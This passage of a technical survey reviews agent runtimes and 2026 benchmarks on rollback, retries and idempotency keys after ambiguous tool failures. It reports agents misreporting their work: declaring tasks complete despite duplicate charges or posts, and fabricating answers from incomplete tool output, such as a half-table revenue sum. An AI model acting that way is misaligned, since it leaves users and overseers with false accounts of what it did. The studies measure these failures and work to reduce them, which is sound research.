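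Staging therefore postpones the unknown outcome without removing it. The delay still helps because the agent has finished its other work by the time the runtime releases the outbox, so fewer steps depend on whether the message arrived. The runtime has also stored the exact message and its key in case it has to resend them.

### How much 45 out of 45 means

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 of these actions, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

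Cordon's developers built this test set themselves by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as mass deletion or sending out material derived from a secret. Those risks closely match the information that Cordon collects. Its record of where results came from lets a program catch a disguised secret, and its staged list of deletions makes a mass deletion easy to count. The perfect score is good evidence that the mechanism works on the problems it was designed for, but it doesn't show what share of real accidents Cordon would prevent, because none of the 45 cases came from real accidents.

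The figure of 14 is a total across separate types of defence, each tested on the five cases in its own category. A company might well run a sandbox, an output filter and approval prompts together, and the test doesn't show how many cases that combination would stop.

All 45 workflows should have been stopped, so a runtime that refused every task would also have scored 45. To address this, Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% either way. These results show that Cordon does not simply refuse every task. A harder test would use harmless tasks that closely resemble the risky ones, such as a request from a user who does want to delete 500 old files.

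Results on tasks that another group wrote without reference to Cordon's rules would also be more convincing. Sah and colleagues, for example, designed *UndoBench* to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover. Its 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios span eight business areas and include lost replies, which none of Cordon's five risk types covers.

There is stronger evidence that Cordon can undo local changes. In 15 trials based on five failed tasks, it restored the workspace every time and the task could continue. Resetting the workspace with the version-control program Git and deleting leftover files worked in 12 of the trials. It failed in the task where the agent had changed file permissions, which Git doesn't fully record. On the 45 risky workflows, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon and every request approved, they took an average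 of 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

### Systems that act first and undo later

Other prototypes let calls take effect immediately and focus on reversing them. They differ mainly in who works out how to reverse each action.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal of this kind. It assumed that people find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge a proposed action. The runtime would carry out the action, show the user what happened and offer to undo it with a reversing call proposed by a language model. For actions that can't be undone, it would limit the damage by restricting what the agent could access. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that both protections are available only where the tools support them.

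*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of agents. For each operation, it stores the reverse operation, the conditions the reversal requires and the state needed for recovery. A language model plans the whole task in advance and identifies the compensations and the inputs they need.

RAC, the log-based prototype by Perera and colleagues, checks the developer's settings for a compensation, then the tool's own definition, and uses a model to choose one only if both lack it. The researchers propose an addition to the Model Context Protocol that lets a tool's definition specify which tool reverses it, so the definition of "book flight" could point to "cancel flight". The tool's developer has to write this only once. In most of their experiments, however, the researchers left the choice to the model.

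Their hardest test asks an agent to book flights for three people, one after another. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. Each system had three attempts with each of two models:

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions for recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
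| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three attempts are far too few to rank the systems, but the GPT-5.4 results are a reason not to rely on a stronger model to fix recovery. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weakened because its published code didn't run and they had to repair it. In another test, they removed the cost limits and had the systems schedule jobs for machines that break down permanently. The repaired SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If those had been cancellations of real hotel bookings, each could have incurred a fee.

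RAC's procedure also handles lost acknowledgements badly, because it marks any call that returns an error as failed. It then retries if the error seems temporary, looks for an alternative tool if that doesn't work, and rolls back the completed actions as a last resort. Suppose a hotel books the room but its reply is lost. RAC may then book a second hotel through another tool, and it has no prompt to cancel the first booking because the log lists that booking as failed. A separate status for unknown outcomes, like the one in Agent libOS, would at least flag the problem.

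STRATUS, a multi-agent system presented in 2025 for repairing faults in cloud services, has a dedicated undo agent. A failed repair must not leave the service worse off than before, so the undo agent reverses the repair's commands before the other agents try again. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two collections of cloud faults, but this result compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the contribution of undo. Cloud configuration is also a favourable case for undo because the operator controls the machines and can usually restore a previous setting, which is rarely possible with a payment or an email.

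### When a rollback is itself unsafe

A rollback that perfectly restores an earlier state can still be wrong if later work relied on what the rollback removes. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations for one of them. If the agent later discovers that it used outdated calendars, the runtime can rerun the first step, but the invitations have already gone out for a time that may not be on the new list.

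DART checks a rollback before allowing it. It identifies the part of the task that failed and looks for a saved state from which only that part would need to run again. It blocks the rollback if a completed later step has used the failed part's output, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that the rules don't allow it to undo. People have to review the possible restore points and these rules in advance. Developers using DART write less recovery code for each failure, but they need to know the structure of the task, which an agent that plans as it goes may not have. *AgentRewind* (2026) raises the same objection. It restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

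Yang and colleagues audited 47 recoveries, of which DART had allowed 35 and blocked 12. They judged none of the allowed recoveries unsafe and none of the blocks unnecessary. If 8% of allowed recoveries were unsafe, an audit of 35 would still find none about 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also reproduced the problem on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. In a scheduling task where later steps had already committed, the task never succeeded after LangGraph's checkpoint was restored, whereas DART succeeded after repeating one step.

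When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe but wasteful. Rerunning is safe for steps that only read or compute, but if the task has already sent invitations, the rerun will send them again unless the calendar service detects the repeated request.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) makes a more general proposal, redefining the guarantees of database transactions for agents. An agent's work becomes a series of units, and the runtime either validates and commits each one or discards and retries it. The runtime must also roll back or compensate external actions when a transaction fails. The experiments, though, are on data analysis. On 104 tasks, the system scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code using the same model. In one subject area, letting failed steps affect the workspace and memory lowered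 the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This is evidence that discarding failed work improves an agent's answers, but no test required the system to reverse a charge or retract a message.

| System | Who supplies the reversal | What the main test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | The author of each tool's adapter | Clean success under injected faults; invalid emails sent |
| Cordon | The runtime, for local files only | Harmful actions stopped before commit |
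| GoEX | A model, where the tool allows undo | It was mainly a design proposal |
| SagaLLM and RAC | A model, or for RAC also developers and tool definitions | Planning and customer-service tasks with failures |
| STRATUS | An undo agent that reverses repair commands | Cloud faults repaired |
| DART | People who review restore points in advance | Safety and cost of partial rollbacks |
| Agentic Transaction | The runtime, by discarding failed work | Accuracy in data analysis |

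These systems are exceptions in their field. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 expose any mechanism for rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues describe these counts as estimates of scope rather than a census, but their searches deliberately included rollback and related topics, so the low count for rollback is unlikely to be the result of looking elsewhere.

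### What every prototype assumes

All of these runtimes can control or reverse only the effects they detect. An agent allowed to run shell commands can send an email without calling the email tool, and a plugin may contact a server that its description doesn't mention. Atomix doesn't protect against calls that bypass its adapters. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default and either rejects tools it can't interpret or records that they crossed its boundary. Cordon's approach is safer, but each tool it rejects makes the agent less useful.

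The runtime also depends on correct information about each tool's effects. When Mohammadi and colleagues put the email tool in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have held back. In a separate test, adapters listed too few of the records that a call touched, and 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. Listing too many only caused unnecessary waiting, so a developer who is unsure should list more records rather than fewer.

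A correct classification can also become wrong, for example when a hotel's free cancellation deadline passes while the transaction is still open. An adapter that chooses the class from the call's arguments will not detect this unless it also records the deadline. With the deadline recorded, the runtime could commit or cancel in time, or at least warn the user.

Finally, the agent must be able to continue with a placeholder instead of a real reply. A confirmation email can easily be held back, but a question to the hotel can't, because the agent needs the answer. Many other actions are harder to hold back than an email because they return a number that the next step needs. If the runtime holds back a bank transfer, for example, the agent has no transfer reference to give the supplier. The placeholder may also mislead the model into telling the user that the transfer has gone through, which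 will be false if the transaction later aborts.

A runtime can avoid this by dividing the task into smaller transactions. It commits the transfer first, gets the real reference, then continues with the rest. Atomix leaves this choice to the developer and suggests grouping the calls of one phase of the agent's work. Smaller transactions give the agent more real replies, but they commit irreversible effects before the runtime can check the steps that follow. For example, the money will already have left the account if the supplier then turns out to have no stock.

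## Experiments that give models failing tools

Most agents run without prototypes like Atomix or Cordon, so when a call times out, the runtime passes the error to the model. The model then decides whether to check whether the call went through, retry it, ask somebody or give up. Several experiments from 2026 give models tools designed to fail and measure how well the models make this decision.

In most of these experiments, the model gets the same error message in two or more simulated worlds that differ only in what the service did. For example, the service charged the card in one world but never ran the request in another. Always retrying is wrong in the first world and never retrying is wrong in the second, so neither habit scores well across both. A ledger that the model can't see records every effect, because the final state can hide a mistake, such as a double charge that the agent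 later refunded.

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) used such pairs for 81 kinds of software engineering task. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. Sun left out partial completion and lists that are slow to update. *FinalityBench* (2026) applies the same idea to payments. In each of its 45 pairs, four business systems show matching records and the authoritative status checks return "unknown", but one payment will settle and the other will fail permanently. The two cases match only at the moment of decision, so an agent that waits and checks again might find a difference.

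Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) also keeps a hidden ledger, but reports results for scripted agents. According to Li, Gopnal Swamy argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the calls, not the prompt, and that keys work only if they stay the same across retries. Scripted agents can demonstrate the second point but not how often a real model changes a key.

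### Nine models and twelve faults

Li's benchmark LIMBO, from September 2026, is much larger, with 25,930 graded runs. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks range from announcing a release on two platforms to an urgent software fix that needs about ten writes across five services.

Li attached one of twelve faults to a chosen write. Eight of the faults left the write's outcome unclear: four kinds of timeout, two kinds of server error, a half-finished batch and a redelivered request. The other four were plain refusals, such as a rate limit. The agent could let time pass on a simulated clock or ask an on-call operator, who knew what had happened to every write that returned an error. It could also finish with a list of operations it was unsure about. Every instruction ended with a request that each action happen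 exactly once.

The table shows how often each model created a duplicate when Li ran it in a minimal loop. The second column combines lost acknowledgements, server errors returned after the action had succeeded, and half-finished batches. In all three cases, an immediate read-back can show what took effect.

| Model | Read-back can settle it | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
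| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 completed 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures. The first six models, which Li classes as frontier models, duplicated 0.5% of writes after a lost acknowledgement, because they nearly always read back before acting. After a misleading server error, they duplicated 8%. GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash duplicated 18% and 47% in the same two situations. The agents completed 99% of tasks in which the original request had never run, so they weren't just avoiding retries.

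After a late commit, the same six frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, got a timeout, checked the list of posts and found nothing. It published the post again, confirmed that it was there, finished the other steps and reported success. The original post appeared 90 simulated seconds after the first request.

Agents that waited longer before resending did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that lags behind, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. Suppose an agent sends an email at 0 seconds, gets a timeout at 30, and the email goes out at 90. If the sent mail folder is two minutes behind, an agent that waits two minutes after the timeout and checks at 150 seconds sees only emails that had gone out by 30 seconds.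 The email won't appear until 210 seconds. Agents that never sent the request again created a duplicate in only 1% of 84 runs.

Redelivery causes no error, and the frontier models all had rates close to 74%. These rates probably depend mostly on which writes were idempotent or accepted an idempotency key.

Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model, the tool contract and the type of fault. For faults that a read-back can settle, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Li added this split after registering the original plan. The planned analysis pooled all the faults, and in it the model accounted for only 9%. The shares depend on which models and tools are tested. In a second experiment with only frontier models, the model's share for faults that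 a read-back can settle fell to 39%.

Some models handle late commits better than others, despite the 8% figure. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 25% is well below Grok 4.7's 72%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. In one published run, GPT-6 Astra continued with other steps after a timeout and asked the operator instead of posting again. That avoids duplicates, but only if someone is available to answer.

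### What keys and waiting achieved

Li then let every non-idempotent write accept a key and updated the tool descriptions to explain the new field, but changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table below combines results from four models. In the last column, a guard in the runtime attached the keys automatically.

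| Fault | Original contract | Keys on every write | Keys on every write, with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

In the late-commit runs, nearly all the remaining duplicates came from 56 retries where the model had sent its first request without a key. Of those retries, 68% produced a duplicate.

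These results assume that the service uses the key to reject duplicates even while the first request is still in flight. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a simulated service that checks each arriving key only against completed requests and doesn't reserve the keys of pending ones. If a retry arrives and takes effect while the original is pending, the original still takes effect afterwards because the service doesn't check its key again. The customer then pays twice, even though the agent used the same key for both requests.

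If a write accepts no key, the runtime can wait before checking whether it took effect. Li's proof about late commits allows this when the delay has a known limit. Li measured how long this takes in two sets of runs. Late requests always took effect after 90 seconds in the first set, and after delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours in the second. Each cell gives the share of runs with exactly the required effects and the average simulated time per run.

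| Policy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No policy beyond the model's own choices | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then read | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then read | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then read | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

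If the delay is short and known, waiting works slightly better than keys did in practice. With the variable delay, even an hour's wait was long enough in only 82% of the simulated worlds. Li also tested an imaginary policy that knew when each pending request would take effect and waited only that long. It got 99% of runs right but took 19.5 minutes per run, so keys save a lot of time even compared with perfect waiting.

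### Safeguards that made strong models less careful

In Li's runs, automatic retries in a client library cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50% and removed most of the difference between models. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell from 79% to 51%, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's from 59% to 48%. A more careful model helps little if other software resends the request before the error reaches the model.

The guard had mixed results when tools kept their original contracts. It attached keys where it could, read back before allowing a repeat, blocked repeats it couldn't check, and added a note to the model's input when an outcome was unknown. This raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's success from 59% to 76%. But after late commits, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate was 71% with the guard and 50% without it, and the model asked the operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Li attributes this to the note, which said the guard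 would check before any identical retry. The guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a pending request.

A stale list can mislead a model in a similar way. One of LIMBO's social platforms offers no way to list posts. When the service had acted despite the error, frontier models duplicated 13% of writes on that platform, compared with 28% where an up-to-date list existed and 31% where the list lagged. The models asked the operator in 87% of runs without a list, but usually trusted a list when they had one.

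This doesn't show that services should remove their lists. The result without a list comes from a single platform, and the simulated operator always knew the answer and replied within 15 simulated minutes. Up-to-date lists were also very useful for the faults they could settle. When agents checked the list before resending after a lost acknowledgement, they created duplicates 0.8% of the time if it was up to date and 13.4% if it lagged. In a smaller matched comparison, removing all statements about lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

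The choice of runtime made little difference. Li ran three production command-line agents, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and they produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the minimal loop. With keys on every write, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four runtimes. However, Li gave all of them the same preamble and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible, which removes some of the differences between real installations.

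Instructions mattered more, at least for weaker models. Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once and reran tasks with six models. For faults where a read-back could show whether an action had happened, the duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% among the weaker models and from 4% to 7% among the frontier ones. Few users would think to include such an instruction, so LIMBO's main figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

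Models did not appear to be more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they sent emails and comments again without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference could be due to chance, but Li's test also couldn't establish that the two rates are equal. Still, a runtime shouldn't rely on the model to recognize that an email is riskier to repeat than a calendar entry.

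The agents' final reports were also unreliable. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. In 80% they also listed no uncertain operation, so someone who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge. Some agents couldn't have known about the duplicate, since a redelivered request looks like an ordinary success. After a late commit, though, the agent had seen a timeout and could have listed that call as uncertain.

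### UndoBench: recovery among agents that can do the task

For UndoBench, published in October 2026, Sah and colleagues ran each workflow twice with the same settings and random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They calculated the recovery rate only from pairs in which the normal run succeeded. A workflow that an agent can't complete even without a fault, such as renewing a subscription, therefore doesn't lower its recovery rate.

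In the main study, agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the service acted but its acknowledgement was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the pairs that counted. The study's two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small and old, but two newer models recovered less often with a simple retry loop. Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 21.1% of the time and GLM-5.2 21.9%, compared with 42.8% for the Llama models.

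These results depend heavily on the retry loop, which resends a call up to three times after any error. Whether resending causes a duplicate depends on the service. Sah and colleagues also tested a method that attaches a key to every write, but only three of the twelve test endpoints honoured keys. Recovery on those three was 100%. Three others prevented duplicates in other ways, for example through a database that refuses to apply the same change twice. On five of the remaining six, every retry of a call that had already taken effect created a duplicate, with or without a key.

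Across all twelve workflows, keys raised the Llama models' recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%. With so few workflows, the improvement could be anywhere from zero to 24 points, even though each workflow was run with 20 random seeds. The effect was much clearer when Sah and colleagues made all twelve endpoints honour keys. The two newer models then recovered 97.2% of the time, up from 33.2% when only three endpoints honoured them, and created no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

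The timing of the fault mattered just as much. When a request failed before changing anything, simple retries by the newer models recovered 78% of the time. When it failed halfway through one of four multi-step operations, neither retries nor keys ever led to recovery. A key lets a service recognize a repeated request but doesn't clean up a half-finished one. In one of the four operations, Git left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

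### RetryBench: one decision under a stated contract

Liu and colleagues, also in October 2026, reduced the problem to a single choice. The model learned that a call had timed out and that a lookup had returned "not found". It then had to retry, retry with a key, wait, stop or declare the outcome unresolved. A program simulated the result of that choice in three situations: the original call had failed, it was still running, or it had finished but wasn't visible yet. In the main study, the prompt included the original key and a note that the lookup might be stale and that reusing the key was safe.

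Liu and colleagues then added a line showing a second key that offered no protection, and varied only its description. When they called it a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna correctly reused the original key in 10 of 40 decisions. It did so in 39 of 40 when they called it an "Alternative key string", and in all 40 without the extra line. With further phrasings, it chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions when the description contained "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times under each of the original descriptions.

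Luna answered without reasoning first and had a short output limit, so it might do better in an ordinary agent. The situation is still realistic, because an agent's context may contain keys from earlier operations in logs or examples. This is another reason for the runtime, rather than the model, to attach the key.

Counting duplicates would have missed part of Luna's problem. When the description was "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna created no duplicates, but it reused the right key in only 22 of 40 decisions and left the outcome unresolved in the other 18, although a safe retry was available. A retry can also succeed by luck. With the "Candidate" wording, Luna retried with the wrong key 11 times, and each of these retries left exactly one effect in the world where the original had failed. Liu and colleagues therefore score whether the evidence justified a retry separately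 from whether the retry worked.

The second experiment offered no key and varied only the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first, mainly on two of the four tasks. The order of the options and the name of an irrelevant key give no information about whether the request took effect.

### Records that disagree with the world

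A model's next step also depends on its history of earlier steps, which a runtime may rewrite to save space, repair a failed step or hand the task to another agent. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that history doesn't match the state of the world.

The first experiment used 319 saved situations in which an agent had stored a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. With the original history, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. Adding a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while a note of the same length with no useful content made no clear difference. Editing the history to show the agent storing the correct value lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%.

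One explanation is that models use the history as a list of remaining work and skip anything marked as done. This can't fully account for the loss, because more of it fell on other entries than on the falsified one. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a record's truth from the effect of its source, because the truthful note came from the user while the false record appeared as the agent's own action.

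The second experiment is closer to a lost acknowledgement. In 65 tasks from AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They independently varied whether the change was present and whether the history contained a receipt reporting success or failure. The same two models then continued, with these rates of success on the whole task:

| What the history contains | Change absent from the database | Change present |
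|---|---|---|
| Success receipt | 28% | 49% |
| Failure receipt | 45% | 38% |

Each receipt helped when it was true and hurt when it was false. In the 40 tasks where the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time after a false failure receipt, but only 4% after a true success receipt. The pattern was also clear in five of six other models, though in one of those five only at a less strict statistical threshold. The exception, GPT-4o mini, repeated the request more than half the time whatever the receipt reported.

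A runtime creates much the same mismatch when it records a timeout as a failure but the request succeeded. The comparison isn't exact, because the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which a timeout doesn't. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test a receipt that marked the outcome as unknown. Such a test would be useful, because that is the receipt a careful runtime should write after a timeout.

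Such mismatches also arose without any intervention. In the source runs for the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks done. In 393 of these, a wrong value was still stored, and the agent had a receipt confirming that it had written that value. Checking whether the value is correct requires more than a receipt, which only shows that the write went through.

### Tools that fail without an error message

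In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied a different kind of false report, in which the agent gives an answer it never properly obtained. They gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system, with small databases and a local web server, and caused nine types of fault. Because most of the tasks involve finding or calculating something, a language model graded each final answer by comparing it with the correct one. Another model gave the same grade 94% of the time.

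Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave correct answers in 19% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of cases they fabricated, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was $48,750.

Agents fabricated most often, in 38% of runs, when a tool returned incomplete data as if nothing were wrong. When the operating system refused access to a file, they fabricated in 15% of runs, and they usually said that they couldn't get the data. To test whether the content of the tool's reply caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after an explicit refusal.

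Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once, so repeated failure was not the main cause of fabrication. When the data was incomplete or garbled, 91% of agents repeated the call at most once, because they had seen no sign of a problem. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. An empty list after a late commit poses the same problem, because it is also a normal reply that omits something important.

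Telling the model never to invent values lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with incomplete data the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Removing the model's written reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%. Adding a second model to monitor the agent and code to compare the agent's answers with the tools' output lowered fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The comparison also missed most cases of incomplete data, because the sum of half the rows matches the rows the agent received.

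### Why the results differ

The studies' results seem to conflict most on lost acknowledgements. Li's frontier models duplicated 0.5% of writes, while the simple retry loop that Sah and colleagues tested produced duplicates in 53% of trials with the Llama models and 58% with the newer ones. This is probably mainly because Li's agents saw the error and could check before resending, whereas the loop resent the call automatically. When Li added automatic retries, strong models did almost as badly as weak ones. The 58% therefore measures the loop and the endpoints, and is little evidence of how good Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgement is.

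Sun's finding that models retry blindly about half the time is harder to reconcile with Li's results because the two studies used different models and tasks. Differences in instructions may explain part of the gap. When the prompt lacked the exactly-once sentence, Li's weaker models created duplicates in 51% of runs with faults where a read-back could show whether the action had taken effect, which is close to Sun's figure.

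GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of the studies, with opposite results. It left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions in a supporting test by Liu and colleagues that offered no key, but created duplicates in 65% of runs with a late commit in Li's benchmark. Liu and colleagues note that they tested a single decision, while Li's agents could make up to 40 tool calls. A model that doesn't retry at one step may still resend the request several steps later, after an empty read-back. The tasks and settings also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a test of isolated decisions could clearly overstate how well a model handles unknown outcomes.

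The studies also differ on whether the model or the fault matters more, but their findings are compatible. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so most of the variation came from neither. Li found that the model mattered most for faults that a read-back can settle. A stronger model is better at using available evidence, such as an up-to-date list or an explicit error. If the evidence doesn't exist yet or looks complete when it isn't, the model has little evidence to use, and a service that accepts keys helps far more.

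Models that recover correctly at similar rates can fabricate at very different rates. In the fabrication study, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered correctly 63% of the time and DeepSeek-V4 68%, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A company that chose between them by success rate alone would miss the difference in fabrication, which matters more.

### What simulated faults can't show

These percentages describe what agents did after experimenters deliberately caused a fault, so they don't estimate how often agents create duplicates in ordinary use. If one write in 10,000 commits late, an agent would create one such duplicate in roughly 18,000 writes at LIMBO's rate of 56%. If one write in 100 commits late, it would create one in about 180. The experiments don't show which figure is closer to the truth for a given service.

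Averages across faults have the same weakness. The drop from 28% to 4% after Li added keys depends on the chosen mix of faults, in which late commits and redelivery are common. With a frontier model, keys would help much less in a service that only loses acknowledgements, because the model rarely duplicates those writes anyway. They would help more in a service behind a queue that often delivers messages twice.

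Simulated services also behave as documented. In LIMBO, a key always works, a list is never more out of date than documented, and the operator answers truthfully. In RetryBench, keys never expire. Real services may not meet these conditions, so the experiments show only that models use reliable guarantees when they have them.

Finally, Sah and colleagues caused only one fault per run. In a real outage, the original request, the read-back and the retry may all fail within a few minutes. An agent that handles each failure well in isolation might still lose track of which attempts are pending.

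## Tests of procedures for resolving an unknown outcome

In most of those experiments, the model chose its own next step after a fault. A runtime can instead follow a fixed procedure, and several studies from 2026 propose and test such procedures. The procedures select from seven moves, each with its own requirements.

| Move | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Query the service | A read path that covers this request, with a known delay before effects appear |
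| Wait | A limit on how late the request can take effect, and enough time before the task's deadline |
| Resend under the same key | A key on the first attempt that is still valid, and a service that suppresses repeats |
| Continue with independent steps | Nothing from the uncertain tool, but the runtime must know which steps depend on it |
| Compensate | A reversing action that is permitted, safe to repeat, and effective even if the original request arrives later |
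| Ask a person | Somebody who can see evidence that the runtime can't |
| Stop and report | Nothing, but the task may stay unfinished |

Zhu and colleagues distinguish a query about a request's history from a query about the current state, which matters when reading a tool contract because the first can show a request as pending when the second finds nothing. They also distinguish services that check permissions when they accept a request from those that check when it takes effect. If an agent's permission ends at 5:00 and a request it sent at 4:55 is due to commit at 5:10, only the service can stop it, because the runtime can't recall a request that the service has accepted.

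Queries and waiting also use up time. In *FinalityBench*, the authoritative query takes five units of simulated time, compared with one for an ordinary read. Once the shipping deadline passes, the customer has cancelled and the agent can no longer ship the order. A runtime can work on independent steps while it waits. If it gives up, Zhu and colleagues recommend handing over the original requests, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work and the actions still allowed.

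### A decision with invented costs

Suppose the subscription renewal has timed out and the payment company does not accept idempotency keys. The costs here are invented: 300 dollars in refunds and lost goodwill for a duplicate charge, 100 for a missed renewal, and 15 for asking an employee who can find out the outcome. Let *p* be the chance that the original request has charged the customer or still will.

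| Move | Expected cost | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.40 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | 300*p* | 6 | 120 | 285 |
| Stop | 100(1 − *p*) | 98 | 60 | 5 |
| Ask | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Resending is cheaper than asking when 300*p* < 15 (*p* below 0.05), and stopping is cheaper than asking when 100(1 − *p*) < 15 (*p* above 0.85). Between those values, the runtime should ask. If nobody were available to ask, it should resend when *p* is below 0.25 and stop when it is above. With a valid key, resending would be safe at any *p*, so the runtime could skip the calculation.

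A read-back changes *p*. Suppose that 60% of such timeouts come from requests that never run, 36% from charges whose reply was lost, and 4% from requests still in flight. Before the read-back, *p* is 0.40 and the runtime should ask. If an up-to-date list shows the charge, the runtime can stop. If the list is empty, the charge could still be in flight but can't have already gone through, so *p* falls to 4/(60 + 4), or 6.25%. Resending would then cost 18.75 dollars on average, and asking is still better. A runtime that ignored late commits would set *p* to zero and resend.

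The answer is sensitive to a number that the runtime is unlikely to know. With 37% lost replies and 3% late commits, an empty list lowers *p* to 4.8%, and resending becomes slightly cheaper than asking. In general, if *m* is the chance that the list misses an effect that has happened or will happen, an empty list changes *p* to

*p*′ = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Reading the list a second time helps less than one might calculate from this formula, because a request still in flight during both reads is missing from both lists. In that case, the second empty result hardly changes *p*. If the list instead missed charges at random 10% of the time, a second empty result would lower *p* from 6.25% to 0.7%.

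### Checking before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests the simplest procedure based on a read-back. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana put a wrapper around each tool, which works as follows:

1. It sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits briefly and runs a check written for that action. The check returns true, false or unknown.
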